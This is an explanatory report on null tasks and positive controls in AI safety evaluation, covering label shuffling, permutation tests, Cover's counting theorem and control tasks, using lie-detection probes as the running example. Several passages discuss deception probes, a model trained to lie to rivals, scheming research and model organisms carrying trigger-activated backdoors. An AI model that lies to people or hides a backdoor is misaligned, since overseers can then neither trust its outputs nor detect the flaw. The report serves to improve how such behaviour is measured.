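# Null Tasks in AI Safety Evaluation: Separating What the Evaluator Can Learn from What the Model Contains

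## How an evaluator's own ability can distort a safety measurement

AI safety evaluation measures properties that bear on the harm an AI model might do, such as a readiness to lie or an ability to carry out cyberattacks. When a property does not show plainly in what the model writes, researchers look for it with a second instrument, which may itself learn from data or bring in a good deal of knowledge. AI companies already use such instruments in the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, has a section on "emotion probes" and another on measuring whether the model recognises a test without saying so.

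A high score from an evaluation instrument can mean that the model has the property being measured, or that the instrument is good enough to reach the score by itself. Researchers use a null task to check for the second possibility. They deliberately remove the property from the measurement, leave everything else unchanged, and see what score the instrument still gets.

### A lie detector that is right 95% of the time

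Suppose that a team wants to know whether a language model represents, somewhere inside, the difference between lying and telling the truth. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, the activations. The team gathers 1,000 statements by the model, half of them lies, and saves the activations that one layer produces for each. On 900 of these it trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies every number in the activation vector *h* by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and answers "lie" whenever

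*w* · *h* + *b* > 0.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe's answers match the team's labels as often as possible. The other 100 statements are held-out data, which are not used in training, so the probe cannot do well on them just by memorizing their labels. It gets 95 of the 100 right.

The probe may have found the model's representation of lying, as the team would like to conclude, or it may have learned the topics or wording of the statements. If most of the lies in the collection concern medicine and most of the truths concern geography, a probe that responds to topic will do nearly as well as one that responds to lying. Testing on held-out statements won't reveal the problem, because they have the same imbalance. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains the general concern: if the activations preserve all the information in the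 input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt's companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, where the classifier's success would not show that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

The test may also be too easy. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers by telling models to play characters such as a flat-earther, and paired them with true answers that the same models gave under ordinary instructions. They point out that the instructions alone reveal which of these answers are false, so a probe only needs to tell the two sets of instructions apart. They therefore made a second version in which the true and false answers were given under the same instructions. They add that the training data of several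 earlier lie detectors had the same problem as the first version.

Selection can do some of the work too. A model may have dozens of layers, and a team can train a probe on each of them, at several positions in the text and with several settings, and then report the best. If 200 probes had nothing to go on and guessed independently, the best of them would still get about 64 of the 100 statements right. That is a long way from 95. But if 200 probes each had a true accuracy of 86%, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one scored 95 or better. (Real probes make overlapping mistakes, which shrinks the effect.)

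The probe may also respond to something that is in the model but is not lying. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on data in which truth was inversely related to something easily confused with it, such as compliance with an instruction or the likelihood of the wording. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. The problem here is more how researchers label what the probe found than the probe's own ability, and several kinds of null task will not detect it.

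### Target, evaluator and capacity

The *target model* is the AI model whose property is being measured. The *evaluator* is whatever turns the target's activations, weights or outputs into a score, such as the probe in the example. It can also be a language model that grades answers as a judge, or one that questions the target as an auditor and reports what it finds. A procedure can be an evaluator too, such as fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Researchers who suspect that a model has an ability it does not show may fine-tune it and test it again, but it can then be unclear whether the training revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

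*Evaluator capacity* is how well an evaluator can score through its own learning or prior knowledge when the target lacks the property being measured. A probe's capacity depends partly on its size and the amount of data it is trained on. But an evaluator can have high capacity without any training on the task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recalls Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that stamped out the answers to sums. Its trainer was doing the arithmetic and unknowingly signalling with a breath when to respond. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in verbalisers, language models that put another model's activations into words. A verbaliser may reconstruct the text that the target was reading and infer a plausible description from that text.

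A piece of notation from Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes the difficulty exact. Belinkov writes the performance of a probe as

PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*<sub>O</sub>, *D*<sub>P</sub>),

where *g* is the probe, *f* the target model, *D*<sub>O</sub> the data behind the target's own training and *D*<sub>P</sub> the labelled data for training and testing the probe. The claim that researchers want to make concerns *f*. The number depends on all four. A null task changes *f* or *D*<sub>P</sub> in such a way that the property is gone, or cuts the evaluator off from *f*, and keeps the remaining procedure as close to the original as possible.

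### What a score means, and what to compare it with

Accuracy is the share of examples an evaluator labels correctly. Its *chance level* is the accuracy expected from guessing. This is 50% when half the examples are lies, but 90% when nine in ten statements are true and the guesser always answers "true".

Most detectors output a score instead of a verdict, and the usual measure of their performance is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example (a lie, say) higher than a random negative one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, chance is 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to rank the examples backwards. Published figures can be very high, such as the range of 0.96 to 0.999 that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites for an earlier deception probe.

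A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. AUROC would have this limit even if the probe's own capacity contributed nothing to its score.

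Chance is often the wrong baseline for a score, because it is what a guesser would get, and an evaluator with any capacity does better than a guesser. If the lie probe can reach 80% on data that contains no information about honesty, its 95% score should be compared with 80%. No general formula gives this baseline, so it has to be measured by running the null task.

### Null tasks and positive controls

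Laboratory scientists have long used similar checks. When a laboratory screens compounds for their ability to stop bacteria from forming a protective film, it leaves some samples untreated and gives others an antibiotic known to work. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) uses this example to show what each control checks. Film should form in the untreated samples but not in those given the antibiotic. If either control gives a different result, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

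This report uses *null task* as an umbrella term for any version of a measurement from which the property of interest has been removed by construction. A *positive control* is a version in which the property is known to be present. Scientists usually call the first a negative control, though Hunter and colleagues find that usage varies a good deal. Some researchers use "negative control" to mean no treatment and others use it to mean the customary treatment, while social scientists use "placebo test" for several different things. Terms vary in machine learning too. Hewitt and Liang use "control tasks", researchers who shuffle labels use "permutation baselines", a well-known paper on explanations of image classifiers uses "sanity checks", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "computational nulls".

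There are four things that a null can remove.

| What the null removes | In the lie-detection example | What the remaining score isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The link between inputs and labels | Shuffle the labels "lie" and "truth" among the statements and train the probe again | What the probe can fit through its own learning |
| The trained weights of the target model | Take the activations from a network of the same design with random weights | What the text and the network's design supply before any training |
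| Part of the input | Keep the instructions and withhold the statement | What the rest of the input gives away |
| The evaluator's access to the target | Ask another language model to pick out the lies, without the target's activations | What the evaluator already knows or can guess |

Shuffling the labels and withholding the statement are null tasks that test for different flaws. Suppose the instructions reveal which statements are lies, and the probe responds only to the instructions. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the instructions as well as to the statements, so the probe's accuracy on held-out data falls from 95% to about 50%. That drop can be mistaken for evidence that the probe detects honesty. Withholding the statement would expose the flaw, because accuracy would stay at 95%. A low score on a null task therefore rules out only explanations that could still have produced a high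 score on that task.

A high null score also needs careful interpretation. A probe that reaches 90% on a null task did not necessarily reach 95% on the real task in the same way, because it may memorise when there is nothing else to learn and still use a real signal when there is one. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure subtracts the null score from the real score. This is a handy summary, but the difference does not measure how much the target model contributed to the real score. A high null score does show that the original result could have come about without the property. Discussing a comparison between two layers of a language model, where a control task had suggested a rival explanation, Hewitt's post says that this "merely reopens the question". Further evidence is needed to show that a distortion actually happened.

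Neither kind of check is routine in research on AI models. Summerfield and colleagues complain that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers would not want, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, such as random activations, among the common faults of research on model internals.

### Too much capacity and too little

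An evaluator with too much capacity can report a property that the model lacks. A company that trusts the lie probe because of such a result will have a monitor that works on the company's own test statements and perhaps nowhere else. If the evaluator has too little capacity, it can miss a property that is present, which may lead to a clean report on a dangerous model. A null task guards against only the first error, because a detector that always answers "no lie" will pass any null task.

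Researchers have often taken a low probe score to mean that a model lacks the information being probed for. Belinkov quotes early probing papers that did so explicitly. But as Barez and colleagues note, accuracy may also be low because the probe is not expressive enough to extract information that is there. The remedy is to test the evaluator on cases where the information is known to be present. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a case in which this test changed how a result was interpreted. The measurement was of how far various directions in a model's activations lay within a region associated with moral content. At one position in the text, directions known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 set by random directions. The measurement therefore could not establish that any other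 direction lacked moral content at that position, even though a low score would have looked like evidence that it did.

Increasing a probe's capacity does not always fix a missed detection. Jayabahu rewarded a model for telling a secret truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, then trained a probe to read the secret from conversations with allies alone. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, close to the worst possible score of 0. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had more training examples, so the comparison is not quite even, but its score shows that the activations still encoded the secret. The first probe failed because of its training data. With allies, the truth and the answer the task called for are always the same, so the labels could not show which of them the probe should follow.

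Changing an evaluator's capacity to reduce one error tends to increase the risk of the other. A smaller probe memorises less and will score lower on a null task, but it may also miss a property that the model stores in a complicated form. This is one reason the choice of probe is contentious. Belinkov describes a camp that favours simple classifiers, and an opposing argument that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of what a model's activations contain. Running a null task and a positive control on the same evaluator at least reveals this trade-off.

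In safety work the positive control is often a *model organism*, a model in which researchers have installed a flaw. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these to laboratory mice with induced diseases, and gives the example of a backdoor that causes harmful behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. If an auditor cannot find the backdoor in a model that has one, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that none exists. Success is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how closely the organism resembles a model with a natural flaw. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), the organism must reliably show the installed behaviour and stay about as capable as the kind of model that researchers want to understand. A clumsily installed flaw may leave traces that a natural one would not, so an evaluator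 may succeed by detecting only those traces.

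## Shuffled labels: what a learner can fit by chance

Shuffling the labels is the easiest null task to set up, because it needs only the data a team already has. The team then retrains the probe on the shuffled labels. Accuracy on the shuffled training examples measures the probe's capacity, because there is no rule to find and the probe can only memorise. Accuracy on held-out examples, collected over many shuffles, gives the null distribution, which is the range of scores the procedure reaches by chance.

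A probe may get 100% of its shuffled training labels right but only about 50% of the held-out ones. Its perfect training accuracy is no reason to dismiss a high held-out score on the real task. A held-out score near 50% on shuffled labels also doesn't show that the probe has little capacity.

### Counting the labellings a linear probe can fit

For linear probes, capacity has an exact formula. With *N* examples and two possible labels, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways to label the set. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these a linear rule can reproduce without a single error. The count depends only on *N* and on the number of adjustable weights, *d*:

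*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1) ],

where (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. The result goes by Cover's name, although Cover traces the proof to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. It requires the examples to be in general position, which means that in any set of *d* or fewer activation vectors, none is a weighted sum of the others.

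The proof is short. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds the examples one at a time. Suppose that a linear boundary separates the first *N* examples under some labelling, and a new example arrives. If a boundary that fits the old labels can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on whichever side one likes, so one labelling of *N* examples grows into two labellings of *N* + 1. If no such boundary exists, the old labels force the new one. Making a boundary pass through a given point uses up one weight, so the labellings that split in two number *C*(*N*, *d* − 1). Hence

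*C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1),

and applying this repeatedly, starting from a single example with its two possible labels, gives the formula.

The four corners of a square are a small test case. A straight line has three weights, one for each coordinate and one for the constant, so the formula says that a line can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two put one diagonal pair of corners in one class and the remaining pair in the other.

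A probe on a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors hold 4,096 numbers, has 4,097 weights, including the constant. If the team trains it on 500 statements in general position, the sum in Cover's formula includes every term and comes to 2<sup>499</sup>. Doubling that gives 2<sup>500</sup>, the number of possible labellings. Whatever the labels, some setting of the weights will therefore reproduce them, so the team can't learn anything about lying from a training accuracy of 100%.

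This remains true up to 4,097 examples, and the probe can still fit most labellings well beyond that. At 8,000 examples, a linear rule can fit about 98% of all labellings. At 8,194, twice the number of weights, it can fit half of them, and at 8,400 only about 1%. Cover called this threshold of two random patterns per weight the separating capacity.

The same count applies to held-out examples. If the team adds a 501st statement, the probe can still fit every possible labelling. Some probes that fit the first 500 perfectly will therefore call the new statement a lie and others will call it true, and the training data alone do not decide between them. In Cover's analysis of random labellings in high dimensions, this ambiguity is practically certain until the examples outnumber the weights two to one. With three examples per weight, it still affects half of new cases. Cover says explicitly that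 the analysis leaves out the clustering of examples by category and the tendencies of training algorithms. These are what let a real probe succeed on new statements. If lies cluster in one region of activation space, and training tends to put the boundary between clusters, the probe will generalise even though it could have memorised random labels.

Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the condition usually fails when data concentrate on a structure with few dimensions, and prove bounds for that case. Let *r* be the number of dimensions that the vectors span, and let *s* be the largest number such that any *s* of the vectors are linearly independent. If *s* is at least 1 and smaller than *r*, the number of achievable labellings lies strictly between *C*(*N*, *s*) and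 *C*(*N*, *r*). Cover's figure is therefore an upper limit. If 500 activation vectors spanned only 50 dimensions, a linear probe could fit almost none of their labellings perfectly, however many components each vector had. If two prompts produce identical activations, no probe can give them different labels.

Training may also fail to find weights that fit shuffled labels perfectly, even when such weights exist. Most probe training penalises large weights, which can leave the probe far from a perfect fit to noise. A practical way to measure how well a particular probe fits noise is to shuffle the labels, train as usual and check the training accuracy.

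### From counting to averaging

Cover's count only credits a perfect fit. A probe that gets 90% of any random labelling right has a good deal of capacity too, and *empirical Rademacher complexity* gives credit for this. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let σ<sub>1</sub>, …, σ<sub>*n*</sub> be random signs, one for each example. For a collection *H* of possible classifiers, the definition is

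*R*(*H*) = average over σ of [ the largest value, over *h* in *H*, of (1/*n*) Σ σ<sub>*i*</sub> *h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ].

The complexity of a collection of classifiers is how well its best-fitting classifier agrees with each random draw of labels, averaged over many draws. When classifiers answer +1 or −1, the agreement is twice the accuracy minus one, so a best fit of 75% counts as 0.5 and a perfect fit counts as 1. A collection with only one classifier has complexity 0, because its fixed answers match random labels half the time on average.

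A line fits 14 of the 16 labellings of the square's corners perfectly. On the other two it can get at most three of the four corners right, an agreement of 0.5. The complexity is therefore (14 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 16, or about 0.94. For the 4,097-weight probe on 500 statements in general position, the complexity is exactly 1.

A team can estimate the quantity by training on several shuffles of the labels, computing twice the training accuracy minus one for each, and averaging the results. The estimate will tend to be low because training may not find the best classifier, but the fit that training achieves is more relevant to an evaluation than the best possible fit.

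### Image networks that memorised noise

In the best-known shuffled-label experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was about 86% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images and 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of its settings. Networks could also fit random labels on images of pure noise. Memorising random labels took only a small multiple of the normal training time.

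This finding challenged the usual explanation of why learning works. In classical theory, training accuracy reliably predicts test accuracy when the learner chooses from a collection of classifiers with low capacity. Zhang and colleagues observed that networks which fit random labels have a Rademacher complexity close to 1, which makes the theory's guarantees too weak to be useful. Yet the same networks did well on real photographs. Standard ways of restraining a network, such as penalties on large weights, improved test accuracy somewhat but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good test accuracy.

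*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the decade of work that followed under the name "benign interpolation", which means fitting the training data perfectly and still doing well on new data. One discovery was double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training set perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further. The favoured explanation is that training is more likely to reach some perfect fits than others. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, gradient descent provably settles on the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

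Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with this. The old theory had a theorem connecting low capacity to good generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for small weights or any other simplicity of an individual classifier. They think the word "simplicity" has made this lack harder to notice. So there is still no agreed general account of when a high-capacity learner will generalise. Evaluators therefore have reason to rely on held-out data rather than on arguments from a probe's size that it will or won't generalise.

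*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that image networks trained on random labels also learn properties of the images themselves. This sometimes helped when the networks were trained further on fresh images, with either real or random labels. Under some conditions the earlier training hurt instead, because the later layers had become specialised. These effects do not matter for a linear probe, which leaves the target model unchanged, but they do matter when the evaluator is a fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning on shuffled examples may change the model in ways that affect its later scores, so a team should not treat the fine-tuned model as equivalent to the original.

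### The permutation test

To find out whether a held-out score could be luck, researchers use a *permutation test*. It goes as follows.

1. Run the whole procedure with the real labels and write down the held-out score, *T*.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples.
3. Repeat every step that used the labels. This includes fitting the probe, and also tuning its settings, choosing the layer and choosing the position in the text.
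4. Score the result in the same way as before.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 *B* times, with a new shuffle each time, and compute

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

The formula follows from a symmetry argument. If the labels have no connection with the activations, the real labelling is just one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any position among the *B* + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top *k* is therefore at most *k*/(*B* + 1). The added 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling itself. Without it, a team whose score beat every shuffle would report *p* = 0, but no finite number of shuffles can show that luck could never have produced the score.

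Suppose a team trains a lie probe on each of a model's 32 layers and reports the layer that does best on 100 held-out statements, half of them lies. The best probe gets 62 right. Random guessing would do that well in a single attempt only about 1% of the time. The team then runs 999 shuffles on that layer alone, and 10 of them reach 62 or better, so *p* = (1 + 10)/1,000 = 0.011. This overstates the evidence because it ignores the choice among 32 layers.

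Suppose the team reruns the 999 shuffles, training probes on all 32 layers for each shuffle and keeping the best score. Now 180 shuffles reach 62, so *p* = 181/1,000 = 0.18. The earlier shuffles did not account for the advantage of choosing the best layer. If the 32 probes made independent errors, about 29% of shuffles would reach 62, but the share is lower because their errors overlap. The team could also have chosen the layer using a separate set of statements and kept the 100 for a single final test. A score of 62 would then have been stronger evidence.

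The number of shuffles limits how small *p* can get. With *B* = 20, a real score that beats every null score gives *p* = 1/21, or 0.048, barely under the customary threshold of 0.05. If a single null score ties or beats the real one, *p* rises to 0.095. A team that runs three such tests and multiplies its *p*-values by three to allow for the extra chances of a false positive cannot get below 0.14. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001, and an estimate near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. Refitting a linear probe a thousand times takes little compute, but fine-tuning a large model that many times takes a lot. A team that can manage only 20 runs would do better to publish all 20 null scores alongside the real one than to rely on the *p*-value.

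A small *p* also does not mean that the effect is large. With 10,000 held-out statements, an accuracy of 52% is four standard deviations above guessing, so it is almost certainly not due to luck. But a lie detector with that accuracy would be useless.

### Scores inflated by search

Choosing a layer is one kind of search, and an evaluator can search without training anything. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, came across a striking case when they tested whether language models can stand in for people in surveys. They asked 37 models to fill in workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian, each time in the role of one of 100 real employees, and compared the structure of the answers with that of human answers. Psychologists describe such structure by factors, underlying traits that each show up in several questions, and give every question a loading that says how strongly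 it reflects a factor. To compare a factor in the models' answers with one in the human answers, they use Tucker's φ,

φ = Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*i*</sub> / √(Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>² × Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub>²),

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are the two loadings of question *i*. A value of 1 means that the loadings are proportional.

Factor analysis returns factors in no fixed order, so the software has to search for the best match between the two sets, and that search raises φ. To measure by how much, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the question labels on the model's loadings 500 times and recomputed φ each time.

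| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models that beat the null (*p* < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of the 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |

By a common rule of thumb, a φ of 0.85 or more counts as fair similarity. On average, work engagement meets this threshold and work performance does not, yet the evidence is much stronger for work performance. One model had a φ of 0.856 on work engagement but was still within the range of its shuffled scores. The model ranked first overall in the study was indistinguishable from chance on engagement with change (*p* = 0.94). Part of the shortfall arises because two models had no usable solution on each of the two change questionnaires and count as failures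 there.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high null for work engagement to its having 17 questions and three factors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the work-performance questionnaire has 18 questions and three factors, and its null is less than half as high. A more likely reason is that the engagement questions all have similar loadings. If the loadings on a factor are 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, shuffling them into 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 still gives a φ of 0.99, so φ would be high for almost any pairing of questions. The 500 shuffles make this obvious, though it is hard to see from the formula or the raw scores.

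Chemists ran into the same problem when predicting the biological activity of molecules. They can compute hundreds of descriptors for a molecule, such as its weight or number of rings, but a typical study has far fewer molecules than descriptors. A program picks the few descriptors that best predict activity. To check the resulting model, chemists shuffle the activity values (*y*) among the molecules and build the model again, a procedure called *y*-randomisation. Rücker, Rücker and Meringer compared several versions of it in 2007 and insisted that each shuffled run must select its descriptors again from the full original pool. A run that keeps the descriptors chosen using the real data skips the selection step, which did most of the fitting.

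Brain imaging involves an even larger search. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and researchers traditionally test each one for a response. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found a small cluster of "active" voxels inside the fish's head when they used a threshold of *p* < 0.001 for each voxel and didn't correct for the number of voxels. With about 8,000 voxels, about eight would pass that threshold by chance on average. The activity disappeared when they applied standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

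People sometimes cite the salmon as proof that brain scans are worthless, but Bennett and colleagues were arguing for a correction that many published studies had left out. Permutation supplies one. Shuffle the labels of the scans, record the highest statistic anywhere in the brain, repeat, and compare each real voxel with that distribution of maxima. This is the 32-layer calculation on a larger scale. (The salmon itself was a different kind of null. The experimenters removed the signal from the subject and left the labels alone, as researchers do with an AI model when they randomise its weights.)

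Correction can hide real effects. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that strict thresholds have made brain imaging look less reproducible than it is, because real but modest effects fall just below the threshold in one study and just above it in another. They recommend also showing the weaker results, with the weakest faded the most. A probing study could likewise plot the scores of all 32 layers against the null, instead of naming only the layer that passed.

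### Examples that belong together

The symmetry argument behind the permutation test relies on the labels being *exchangeable*, meaning that if they had no connection with the inputs, every rearrangement the test uses would be as likely as the observed order. Labels in AI evaluation are often not exchangeable, because researchers make large datasets by producing many variants of a few originals.

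Suppose a team tests a probe on 100 held-out examples, made up of ten statements paraphrased ten ways each, and all paraphrases of a statement share its label. A probe that can't detect lying will still tend to get all ten paraphrases of a statement right or all ten wrong. A score of 70% is then weak evidence, because the chance of getting at least seven of ten statements right by luck is 17%. But if the team shuffles the labels of all its examples individually, the same score will look like overwhelming evidence. Paraphrases no longer share a label, so the null distribution is that of 100 separate guesses, where the chance of 70% or better is about one in 25,000.

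The remedy is to relabel related examples together. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, did this when testing whether a model's activations register how a piece of evidence bears on a causal claim. The evidence might favour the claim, challenge it, leave it unresolved or concern some other claim. They trained a linear probe to tell these four labels apart, using 144 prompts, eight from each of 18 study scenarios. For every permutation, they drew a random one-to-one remapping of the four labels for each scenario and applied it to all eight prompts. For example, "favours" might become "unresolved" throughout one scenario and "challenges" throughout the next.

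After such a remapping, prompts from the same scenario that shared a label still share one. But the labels no longer have a common meaning across scenarios, which a probe would need to succeed on new scenarios. If Kong and Li had shuffled the 144 labels individually, the shuffled probes would have had to learn from closely related prompts with contradictory labels, and might have done worse than the real probe for that reason alone.

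They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three models, refitting the probe each time and scoring it on a separate benchmark whose labels they left unchanged. The two prompts in each of the benchmark's 49 pairs contain the same evidence but ask about different claims, and a pair counts only if the probe labels both correctly. The real probes labeled between 18 and 21 pairs correctly. Every test gave *p* = 0.001, the smallest possible value (1/1,001), so no null score reached the real score in any test. Kong and Li had fixed the layer and the penalty on large weights before they looked at the benchmark, so there was little selection to repeat within each permutation. In the one permutation test where they tuned the penalty, they tuned it again inside every permutation.

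Grouping reduces the number of distinct arrangements. Eighteen scenarios with 24 possible remappings each still allow about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is plenty. But if a dataset has two labels and only four groups, and the team swaps or keeps the labels of each group as a whole, there are only 16 arrangements. However many shuffles the team runs, the *p*-value then cannot be expected to fall much below 1/16, because about one in 16 of them reproduces the real arrangement. A dataset with thousands of prompts may therefore be too small for the test if the prompts were built from four templates.

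### Which null hypothesis the shuffle tests

Permutation tests are much older than machine learning. Polina Golland and Bruce Fischl applied them to trained classifiers in medical imaging in 2003. Their problem resembled probing, with very long vectors, few subjects, and a classifier that separated two groups of scans better than chance. They took the accuracy on held-out scans as the statistic, shuffled the group labels, and trained again. The method needs no formula for how a classifier's accuracy should vary, which is a great advantage when the classifier is complicated.

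In 2010 Markus Ojala and Gemma Garriga asked what a classifier's success in such a test rules out, and distinguished two null hypotheses. The first is that the inputs and labels are unconnected, which the ordinary label shuffle simulates. A classifier will beat this null if it finds any connection, and most real datasets contain some. The second is that the inputs and labels are connected, but the features vary independently of one another within each class. To simulate this, they kept the labels in place and shuffled each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. This preserves each feature's relation to the label but removes any pattern that depends on a combination of features.

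If diagonally opposite corners of the square share a class and each corner has many examples, a classifier trained to draw curved boundaries will score 100%. Neither coordinate is informative alone, since each class is split evenly between left and right and between top and bottom. Shuffling each coordinate within each class scatters both classes over all four corners, and the classifier drops to chance. If one coordinate had been enough to determine the label, the same shuffle would have left the score at 100%. So a classifier can score well above the label shuffle but no better than the within-class shuffle, in which case there is no evidence that it relied on combinations of features.

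Neither shuffle shows which connection a classifier found. A further check by Kong and Li illustrates this. They gave one of their models the evidence without the claim it was supposed to bear on, and trained the probe on those activations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the three labels that occur in the benchmark, was 0.498, compared with 0.659 for the full prompt and 0.333 for always giving the same answer. Much of the probe's advantage over guessing can therefore come from the wording of the evidence alone. As with the instructions that gave away the lies, a label shuffle would not have revealed this. Paired scoring does, because the two prompts in a pair are identical without the claim, so the probe cannot label both correctly.

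A probe may also do well on held-out text because it has memorised each word's label and the same words appear again. An ordinary shuffle gives a word different labels in different places, so a probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing consistent to memorise and its held-out score drops to chance. To measure how well a probe can score by memorising words, each word must keep the same random label wherever it appears.

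## Control tasks: random labels that can only be memorised

Hewitt and Liang introduced this kind of null in 2019 and called it a control task. They worked with words. Linguists distinguish a word *type*, such as the dictionary entry "bank", from its *tokens*, the occurrences of "bank" in a text. Tokens of one type usually share a grammatical label, so a probe can do well by memorising types, even if the target model doesn't represent grammar.

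This shortcut can produce high accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a part-of-speech probe on the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A word's vector at that layer is the same in every sentence, so the probe had no access to context. It still tagged 93.7% of test words correctly.

### One random label per word

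For part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), Hewitt and Liang used a standard collection of English sentences with 45 tags. They drew one tag at random for each word type, in proportion to how common the tags are in the real data, and gave that tag to every token of the type. If "bank" was assigned "adverb", it was labelled an adverb in every sentence, in both the training and test data. They then trained the probe on these labels with the same activations as before.

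The labels are random, so the target model cannot have learned them beforehand. The probe can still memorise them and apply them to new sentences because they are consistent.

Even a perfect memoriser cannot know the label of a word that never appeared in training. If *s* is the share of test tokens whose types did appear, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, the ceiling on control accuracy is

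*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

With *s* = 97% and *c* = 10%, for example, the ceiling is 97.3%. A low control accuracy therefore means little unless the ceiling is high.

Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog slept", the head of "the" is "dog". The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so Hewitt and Liang could not give each word type a random position. Instead, they gave each word type one of three behaviours with equal probability: always pointing to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last.

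### What the probes could memorise

The table gives the percentage accuracies on ELMo's first contextual layer. Selectivity is the real accuracy minus the control accuracy. For heads, the simplest probe is bilinear, which means it scores pairs of words with a single matrix of weights.

| Probe | Part of speech: real / control | Selectivity | Heads: real / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
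| Linear or bilinear, default settings | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default settings | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Linear or bilinear, with dropout | 97.1 / 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 / 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 / 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned for selectivity | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
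| One hidden layer, tuned for selectivity | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |

(The paper's running text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that is the figure with dropout.)

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6. The 0.1-point gain could easily come from the probe's extra capacity. On predicting heads, the hidden layer adds 3.3 points to the real score, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some information about sentence structure. But the probe with the hidden layer scores slightly higher on the control task than on the real one.

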